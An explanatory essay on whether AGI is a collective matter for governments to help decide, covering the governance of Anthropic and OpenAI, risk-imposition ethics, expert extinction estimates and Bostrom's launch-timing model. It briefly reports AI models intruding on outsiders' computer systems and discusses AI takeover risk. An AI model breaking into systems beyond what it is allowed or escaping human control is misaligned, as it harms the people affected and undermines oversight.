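# Whether the Benefits and Risks of AGI Are a Collective Matter That Governments Must Help Decide

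## The claim, and who decides about AGI today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though researchers disagree about the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

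American federal documents written after September 2026 may use "superintelligence" to mean ordinary software. That month, President Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Frontier developers decide whether to build AGI, how to build it and how fast, but their decisions could harm other people. In 2026, models at several companies intruded on outsiders' computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this pattern as industry-wide in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Because the risks extend to others, some argue that AGI is a collective matter, meaning that the people who bear its risks should share in its benefits and in the decisions about it, and that governments must help make those decisions.

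### Four decisions

The phrase "building AGI" covers at least four decisions. The earliest is to start a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. A company's executives and board make much of this decision well in advance, when they order the computing capacity. Very large orders then give the company strong reasons to train. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

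A company's staff can use a new model internally before any customer has seen it. The decision to do so may now be the most important of all because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Anthropic has also built its business plan around recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

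The decision the public sees is whether to release a model to customers. The developer makes that decision, at least formally, under its own safety policy. At OpenAI, a committee of the parent nonprofit can block a release.

Nobody decides how fast the field as a whole moves. Each company sets its own pace in response to the others, and the field's pace results from each refusing to fall behind. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, concedes that some useful forms of coordination among competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the others do. The US government had not taken over the decision by the autumn of 2026 either. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI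 safety. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

So for three of the four decisions the answer is "the company", which only moves the question along. Someone controls the company.

### Anthropic: four trustees and seven founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, states that its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must therefore consider the people exposed to the company's risks, but those people have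 no vote.

Two small groups choose Anthropic's directors. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the trust explained that it would bring together experts in AI and ethics and, over time, give them the power to elect most of the board. It now elects four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and appoint their own successors by majority vote. Four trustees held seats in October 2026 and a fifth seat was empty, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The four were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think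 tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The other group, the company's seven co-founders, together holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no right to profits. This lets them elect the remaining three directors. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, and that the share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Amazon and Google own 14.6%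 and 13.4% of the stock, but their class of shares has no vote on general matters.

Eleven people, then, choose all seven directors of a company that says its technology could pose existential risks. The arrangement usefully keeps the largest investors from dictating to the board, and its four trustees, who have no financial stake, are a real check on the profit motive. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei recalled that some investors feared "this body of random people" might steer the company against shareholder value.

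It is less clear how much the trustees can check the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they vote together, and judges that its members look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public, and presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. The trustees' main power is also indirect. They elect and remove directors, and the directors oversee the managers who start training runs and release models.

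### OpenAI: a foundation and its company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this structure as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together.

The terms come partly from two state officials. In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of stock, "Class N". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the nonprofit would also have the sole power to remove directors, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI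 restructure*. But the California memorandum uses "sole" only for appointment, and *November update*, by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who had opposed the original plan, describes the power to fire directors as non-exclusive.

Jennings also secured a more direct safeguard. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions up to "halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, and the company's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. The committee's power is formally a veto over release, one of the four decisions, but it is uncertain whether it covers the others. Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the company's articles give the nonprofit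 sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them. A training run or the use of a new model inside the company might count as one. The two boards would presumably have to settle that between them.

The Foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners of the agreement's first year, found that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, did not also sit on the company's board. The other nine serve on both boards, so they oversee themselves. One could argue that the overlap brings the nonprofit's mission into the company's boardroom, but it provides little independent review of the company's decisions.

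OpenAI appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and safety committee in September 2026, giving Christiano one of the board's eleven votes. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level", referring to the risk of irreversibly losing control over AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that two months later Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% and said of the AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

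OpenAI's case does differ from Anthropic's in that public officials had a hand in the design. They could take part because OpenAI was a charity, and California's conditions rest on charitable trust law, not on any law about AI. They would not have had this power over a developer that had never been a nonprofit.

### Who decides what counts as AGI

For several years, even the meaning of "AGI" was a matter between two companies. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, pieced the story together from public statements. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

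Applying such a clause requires a test for AGI, and the Charter's definition does not supply one. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the two companies had agreed on a financial test: OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had published neither the panel's criteria nor its membership, which left the decision with the parties that had the most money at stake. In February 2026 both companies affirmed that the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended contract, under which its payments to Microsoft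 run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause is no longer in effect.

Two firms may define a word in their contract however they like, and the definition binds nobody else. But OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, depends on the same word, and while the clause lasted, the arrival of AGI would have moved very large sums of money. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the working definition also determines when someone can say that AGI has arrived, and with that, whether and when regulation starts.

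Aguilera Briones compares three well-known yardsticks for AGI that measure different things. Google DeepMind's scale grades how well a system performs and how broadly. A proposal with 33 authors tests for the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim that AI systems were already AGI passed on a performance measure and failed on others. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those verdicts may have changed, but better models will not settle which yardstick to use. A law written to take effect "when AGI arrives" would be open to the same dispute.

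### What developers first said

This private control departs from what the developers originally said they wanted. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to AGI that benefits everyone. In 2020 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that success might let the company capture "all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted the remark to oppose OpenAI's restructuring plans. In February 2023 OpenAI said it wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared".

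In May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence", in which they proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds within which AI systems operate.

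Amodei's best-known remark on the subject comes from the same 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Asked who would be in control if Anthropic made the decisive breakthrough, Amodei described the Trust, then said that neither Anthropic nor any other body should be "the entity that makes decisions about AGI on behalf of humanity". *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition*, by Rufo Guerreschi, reproduces the rest of the answer, in which Amodei said that either Anthropic would have to add people from around the world to its governing body, or "some broad committee somewhere" would manage every company's AGI. Amodei added that one should not be "overly constructive and utopian" about it, and that it was time to start thinking about the governmental bodies that could deal with the problem.

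These statements were not binding, but they show that the idea of AGI as a collective matter did not begin with the companies' critics. The leading developers have not dropped it. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in a plan for pacing the industry that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But the public does not elect any trustee or director at either company.

### Three claims in one

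"Widely and fairly shared" ran together things that need separate arguments. The view that AGI is a collective matter contains three claims:

1. The benefit claim: people who bear the risk of AGI have a right to a share of its gains.
2. The decision claim: people who bear the risk have a right to a say in whether, how and how fast companies build it.
3. The government claim: governments are the right means of exercising that say.

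A person can accept only the claim about benefits. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, in shares that carry a right to profits but no general vote. If a much larger fund of that kind paid everyone on earth a yearly sum, people would share in the gains without having any influence on the next training run, and some would consider that fair.

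People can also hold the decision claim on its own. Residents who fear an explosion at a planned chemical works nearby may demand a hearing, and even the power to refuse permission, without wanting a share of the profits.

Someone else might accept both and still reject governments as the means. A citizen of a dictatorship has the same stake in AGI as anyone, but little reason to think the dictator represents them. Amodei's idea of widening a company's governing body to include people from many countries would give such a citizen at least a chance of a voice without going through a government.

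Someone can also want governments in charge without caring about either of the other claims. A defence official may want the state to license training runs because a hostile power could steal the resulting model. The official accepts only half of the government claim, since the state would decide, but for its own security and not on behalf of the people exposed to the risk. An argument for state control is therefore not necessarily an argument for giving the public a say through the state.

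The benefit claim and the decision claim, as their defenders usually put them, both start from the assumption that a company owes something to people it puts at risk without their consent. If that assumption is wrong, each claim needs other support.

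## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

A risk externality is a chance of harm that an activity places on people who have no part in deciding to do it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives an example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new OpenAI model might put at risk.

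A rule against putting other people at risk without their agreement would forbid driving, because drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk of death on every trip without asking them first. Decker makes this point against opponents of AGI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adding that people also risk one another's deaths when they pass on the flu. The fact that building AGI imposes a risk therefore cannot settle whether it is acceptable, which also depends on how large the risks and benefits are.

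Doctors may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, but if everyone could veto a dam or a power station in the same way, nobody would build one. Any rule weaker than a veto leaves some people bearing a risk they never accepted. Häggström concludes that informed consent, as medicine understands it, does not carry over well to large engineering projects. Some risks must therefore be permissible without everyone's consent, and philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which.

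### Paying for a risk or forbidding it

The libertarian Robert Nozick took up this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he gave individuals such strong rights that he had to defend even a minimal state against anarchist objections. According to Reason's review of the book, the hard cases were acts that only risk violating someone's rights, because it is unclear what entitles anyone to stop them.

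One answer is to let people impose any risk on others as long as they pay for the damage. Nozick objected that people would then live in fear of harms that no payment could make up for, and that nobody would compensate those who were frightened but not harmed. A community may therefore forbid some risky acts. But as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, those who forbid an activity for their own safety must also compensate the people they restrain. In Nozick's example, if we bar someone with epilepsy from driving, we should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. We owe nothing, however, to someone we stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

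Driving fits this scheme well, since drivers can insure themselves and few pedestrians live in fear of cars. Nuclear reactors fit less well. Many countries require operators to insure against accidents, but usually only up to a limit, so a very large accident could leave victims without full compensation. An AGI developer can compensate a company whose computers its model has broken into, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so the scheme leaves only prohibition for that risk.

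A government that forbids a training run would then owe the developer compensation if the developer is more like the driver with epilepsy than the roulette player. The roulette player seems the closer comparison, because training frontier models is not an ordinary activity that people need in their daily lives. But Nozick does not say how probable a harm must be before an act is dangerous enough to forbid, and a developer who thinks the risk is one in a million will reject the comparison.

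### A fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. He argues that an exposure can be justified if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

This explains why driving is acceptable better than the argument that the risk is small. A pedestrian who never drives still depends on ambulances and delivery vans, and most people sometimes drive. People therefore impose risks on each other under rules that apply to everyone. A reactor distributes risks and benefits less evenly, because people living beside it bear more of the danger and get the same electricity as people far away. Stricter safety standards or cheaper power for the neighbours could correct that imbalance.

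AGI currently falls well short of Hansson's condition. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as a founder of Anthropic, but has no comparable power to endanger the founder and no assurance of a share in what the founder gains. The condition requires an advantage for each person exposed to the risk, so a developer could meet it by ensuring that everyone benefits. This is one basis for the fairness argument for sharing AGI's benefits.

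### Prospects before the event, harm after it

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so a million mild headaches never outweigh one death. Risk is a problem for this view because a person's complaint looks very different before and after the outcome is known.

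In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging people's complaints about a policy ex ante (beforehand), by the expected value the policy gives each person. On this view, driving is easily justified, since nearly everyone gains more from roads than they lose from a tiny chance of being run over. A reactor is justified if its neighbours can also expect to gain more than they lose.

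The alternative is the ex post view, which assesses people's complaints by the harm that actually results. A pedestrian killed by a car has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to walk to work if driving were banned, so this view seems to forbid driving. *The Luckless and the Doomed*, which defends the view, accepts that its supporters must explain why it does not rule out a range of valuable activities. On the ex ante view, if the risk was a good gamble for the pedestrian, their complaint was answered before the car hit them, so it is hard to see why the driver owes the family anything. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes this objection, and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should adopt the ex post view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

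The ex post view does not quickly settle whether building AGI is wrong, because people could die either way. In a catastrophe, everyone alive would have the gravest complaint there is. But if AGI could cure fatal diseases, people who die because nobody built it would also have lost their lives. The ex ante view settles the question only after someone estimates the odds and the gains.

### What 82 million expected deaths leaves out

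Suppose that building AGI carries a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 82 million. Each person would face a 1 in 100 chance of dying, the same odds that the taxi passengers turned down.

A policy certain to kill 82 million people chosen at random has the same expected death toll as a policy with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and each person is equally likely to die. But under the first policy, more than eight billion people survive to mourn, punish those responsible and rebuild, while under the second there is a 1% chance that nobody does. Comparing only expected deaths misses this difference. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Häggström uses Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people, so a 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 100 trillion lives. Häggström nonetheless considers such calculations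 a detour, because the people now alive are reason enough for concern.

Adding up expected gains and losses also leaves out who imposes a risk and who bears it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that in expected-utility reasoning a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another, and that exposing yourself to a danger counts the same as exposing someone else. Yet a mountaineer who accepts a 1% chance of dying is brave or foolish, while one who rolls boulders towards a village with a 1% chance of killing someone is a criminal.

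Finally, a single percentage does not show how many times the risk will be taken. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

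### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the odds vary enormously. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about human extinction or a similar outcome in four different wordings, and each respondent who finished it answered two of them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports a median answer of 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. Half the researchers therefore put the chance at 5% or more, and they answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

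In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting for leading figures in existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. Most of these people work on such risks because they already take them seriously, and the question was not limited to AI. Estimates varied even more in a forecasting tournament that included both experienced forecasters and subject experts. The middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year is higher than many people's estimate for the century.

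Some of the spread in estimates comes from how the question is asked. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others use it more broadly, and that no scientific method can determine the odds. Asking for a number may also prompt people to consider extinction when they otherwise wouldn't. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a secondhand account, describes a University College London survey that used open-ended questions, in which few researchers brought up extinction. That is weak evidence about how likely they think it is, because a person can think something 5% likely without naming it when asked what worries them.

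Critics draw the stronger conclusion that guesses like these cannot ground any duty. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they think speculation about future catastrophe distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They are partly right. If any imaginable catastrophe created a duty to stop, nobody could cross a street, since even that has a minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war. And at one in a million, the low end of the tournament's estimates, the risk from AGI to each person starts to look like an everyday risk. Häggström calculates that it would still mean about 8,000 expected deaths, but declines to call the risk forbidden on that ground alone, because decision theorists disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous harms.

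People who impose a risk on others can have a duty to investigate it, whether or not they have a duty to stop. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Most thought it very unlikely, but the project still assigned three of them to investigate. Their report agreed with the majority and ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. But nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability at the time, and it would have been outrageous not to check.

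Outsiders also have reason to be warier than the experts. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson observes that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. If an expert puts the danger near zero, any large error must be an underestimate. Häggström would therefore have developers show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. That seems a fair demand of anyone who endangers people without asking them. But no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, so nobody can fully meet that demand, and someone still has to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

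### Bostrom's case for accepting some risk

The discussion so far has treated life without AGI as the safe option, but about 170,000 people die every day, or 82 million in about 16 months. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, people would also die because of delay. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, bases an argument on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal.

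The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

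(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%, which is still far above most experts' estimates.

In practice developers could wait while researchers made the technology safer. Bostrom's second model therefore sets two dangers against each other. Someone with 40 years left has a yearly chance of dying, m₀, of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch it drops to m₁, or 1/1,400. Meanwhile the risk of a catastrophic launch starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r as safety work advances. The launch date that gives people the most years of life is

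t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if that comes out at zero or less. These are some of the resulting waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

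In the middle row, the risk falls by 10% a year, and the formula implies launching once it reaches about 19%, however high it was at the start. At that point, another year of safety work would remove about two percentage points of risk. But a person would lose about as much from the chance of dying during that year, before the launch, so waiting longer would bring no net benefit.

Bostrom then values future years at 3% less for each year of delay, which lengthens the 8-month wait to 2.6 years. Where the risk starts at 50% and never falls, the same discount changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. A further version also assumes that life after AGI is twice as good and that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people would then wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of about 21%. Bostrom also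 expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His tentative advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Damon Binder's earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), gave a similar but less extreme result. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would rationally accept a higher one.

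Bostrom's argument seriously weakens the claim that any appreciable risk of extinction is obviously intolerable. Someone with terminal cancer may reasonably want AGI soon, and a ban would be a loss to that person. But the paper counts only the length and quality of the lives of people now alive. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and denies in replies to readers that this narrow standpoint is the one to adopt all things considered.

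### Objections to the surgery comparison

Death is the worst outcome in Bostrom's model. A person who loses the gamble loses 40 years of life, which is small compared with the 1,400 years a winner would expect to live, so the acceptable risk comes out very high. One reader objected that a nearly successful attempt to control AI could leave most people in permanent servitude, especially if the AI obeyed a few powerful owners. The model excludes this outcome because it assumes that life after AGI has positive quality. Including it changes the result a great deal. If servitude also lasted 1,400 years, and each year of it were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the gamble would be worth taking only if the chance of servitude were below about 49%, even with no chance of extinction. If each year were twice as bad, the limit would be about 32%.

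The results also depend on how much people care about anyone besides themselves. Jan Kulveit, another reader, pointed out that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to delay, but concern for ageing parents is a reason not to. He agreed that humanity's survival needs a separate analysis, but doubted that voters and governments give much weight to people not yet conceived. Even a little weight may justify a much longer wait. A third reader re-ran the basic model on the assumption that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

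Unlike most surgery, AGI may not be a last resort. Several readers complained that the main models give little weight to other routes to longer life, such as ordinary medical research or narrower AI tools. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but thinks it has been slow so far.

Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Under the formula, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left does best by waiting about four years. Whoever picks the launch date is therefore trading some people's lives against others'.

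The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against their will wrongs that patient, even if the operation succeeds and was the best thing for them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and suspects that most people would find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Overriding them to increase their life expectancy would be drastic paternalism.

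Kulveit similarly objected that in Bostrom's version a social planner decides about the operation. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study what would serve people's interests without saying who should choose. That is a fair defence of the paper as an analysis, but it also means that developers cannot treat the paper as permission to go ahead. Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and cannot be asked, but most people can be asked about AGI. Häggström would want the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. A further difficulty is how far a vote can stand in for consent.

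A defender of Bostrom can reply that a ban has the same flaw, since nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to wait. This is the best argument on that side, and its success depends on whether withholding a possible cure is as serious as exposing someone to a new danger. Most people do not treat the two alike. A dying patient may choose a dangerous operation for themselves, but has a much weaker claim to one that also endangers everyone else.

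Even if interests are all that matter, the 97% figure depends on everyone who survives the launch getting the medicine. For a person who would never receive it and gains nothing else from AGI, the inequality becomes (1 − x) × 40 > 40, which no risk above zero satisfies.

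## Whether bearing the risk earns a share of the benefits

Developers could make sure that everyone gains something from AGI, and Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that fairness requires it. The argument, from the book's fourteenth chapter, runs roughly as follows:

1. A project to build superintelligence puts everyone alive in danger.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to the danger.
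3. When a project endangers people who have not agreed to it, fairness requires that they share in the gains if it succeeds.
4. Everyone alive should therefore share in the gains from superintelligence.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she bears part of the risk, fairness entitles her to "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well.

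The girl has not agreed to anything, and how much danger she is in depends on estimates of catastrophe, which vary enormously. The claim that being in danger entitles her to a share of the gains needs more defence. Suppose someone takes a neighbour's savings without asking, bets them at a casino and wins. Most people would think the neighbour should get some of the winnings as well as the savings. But the neighbour's money made the bet possible, whereas the girl's exposure to danger does nothing to help build an AI. She is more like a villager living downwind of a factory. The factory's owners owe the villagers something for the danger, regardless of how much profit the factory makes.

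Compensation for a risk can therefore differ greatly in size from a share of the gains. Suppose each person would want $10,000 to accept a 1% chance of death, and proportionately less for a smaller chance. A developer whose project carried a 1% risk of extinction would owe 8.2 billion people $82 trillion, about as much as the world produced in 2017. If the risk were one in a million, the developer would owe each person one dollar, even if it went on to earn trillions. Bostrom and colleagues treat compensation and benefit sharing as alternative ways to meet the same demand, but the risk by itself supports only compensation. A claim to a large share of a fortune made at little risk needs some further reason.

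### The common good principle and universal benefit

In the same chapter, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The principle demands more than the fairness argument does. A company that sent everyone on earth a small yearly payment and kept the rest might have treated them fairly, but it would hardly be working only for the benefit of all.

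Bostrom nonetheless thought that the principle left room for profit. A firm could pay its shareholders in the usual way up to a high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and distribute only the excess evenly among humanity. States could make a similar promise that would apply if one of them produced more than 90% of the world's output. Bostrom wanted companies and researchers to adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and governments to write more exact versions into law later.

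A participant in an online reading group on the book objected, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 28*, that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it. That is a reasonable worry about any promise that nobody can enforce. Bostrom hoped that a norm adopted early would have time to become established.

One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up around a 2017 conference in California, is called shared benefit: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to it. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, took it as a message to whoever gets advanced AI first: "It's not yours." The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the principle assumed consequentialism, the view that only the results of an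 act make it right or wrong. He worried that this view might permit severe harm to a few people for the sake of a larger benefit to many.

Lin's objection has some force against the phrase "as many people as possible", because a developer could leave out a remote minority whenever reaching them cost too much. The objection is much weaker against Bostrom's fairness argument, in which each endangered person has a separate claim to a share of the benefits, and benefits to others cannot cancel that claim.

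Bostrom and colleagues turned that claim into "universal benefit", a criterion for judging AI policies. Under this criterion, everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence, or whom the transition could harm, should get some share of the benefit. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the weight that people of any political outlook give to sharing, without assuming a particular view about equality.

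Part of their answer is that generosity would take only a small share of a much larger economy. They calculated that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay everyone then alive $40,000 a year. Someone who opposes a basic income today because of its cost might accept it on those terms. They also argued that it would matter little whether an immensely rich state gave away 0.1% or 10% of its income, as long as it gave away something. They therefore added a criterion called "epsilon-magnanimity", under which someone should spend a tiny fraction of the world's resources once that fraction is enough to meet basic needs, or to achieve other goals that people oppose only because of the cost.

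Another of their criteria, continuity, partly counts against this. It favours a transition without needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power. That would guard against one company ending up with everything, but it would also protect people who are already rich.

### Why selfish parties might agree to share

An appeal to fairness persuades only people who care about fairness, but Bostrom also made a prudential argument for sharing that a purely selfish party could accept. Most people value extra wealth less the more they already have, so when the gains are enormous, a guaranteed share is better for them than a small chance of getting everything.

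Imagine 1,000 parties with equal wealth and equal chances of building superintelligence first. The prize is a million times what each party owns now. They can race for it, with the winner taking everything, or agree in advance to split it equally, in which case each gets 1,000 times its present wealth. Suppose that a party's utility, or how well off it is, equals the natural logarithm of its wealth, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. If we count present wealth as 1, each party's expected utility is:

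- with an equal split, ln(1 + 1,000) ≈ 6.91
- with a race, (1/1,000) × ln(1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.014

A party's average wealth is the same under the race and the split, but the split is worth about 500 times as much to it. A party would give up its place in the race for a guaranteed increase of only 1.4% in its present wealth.

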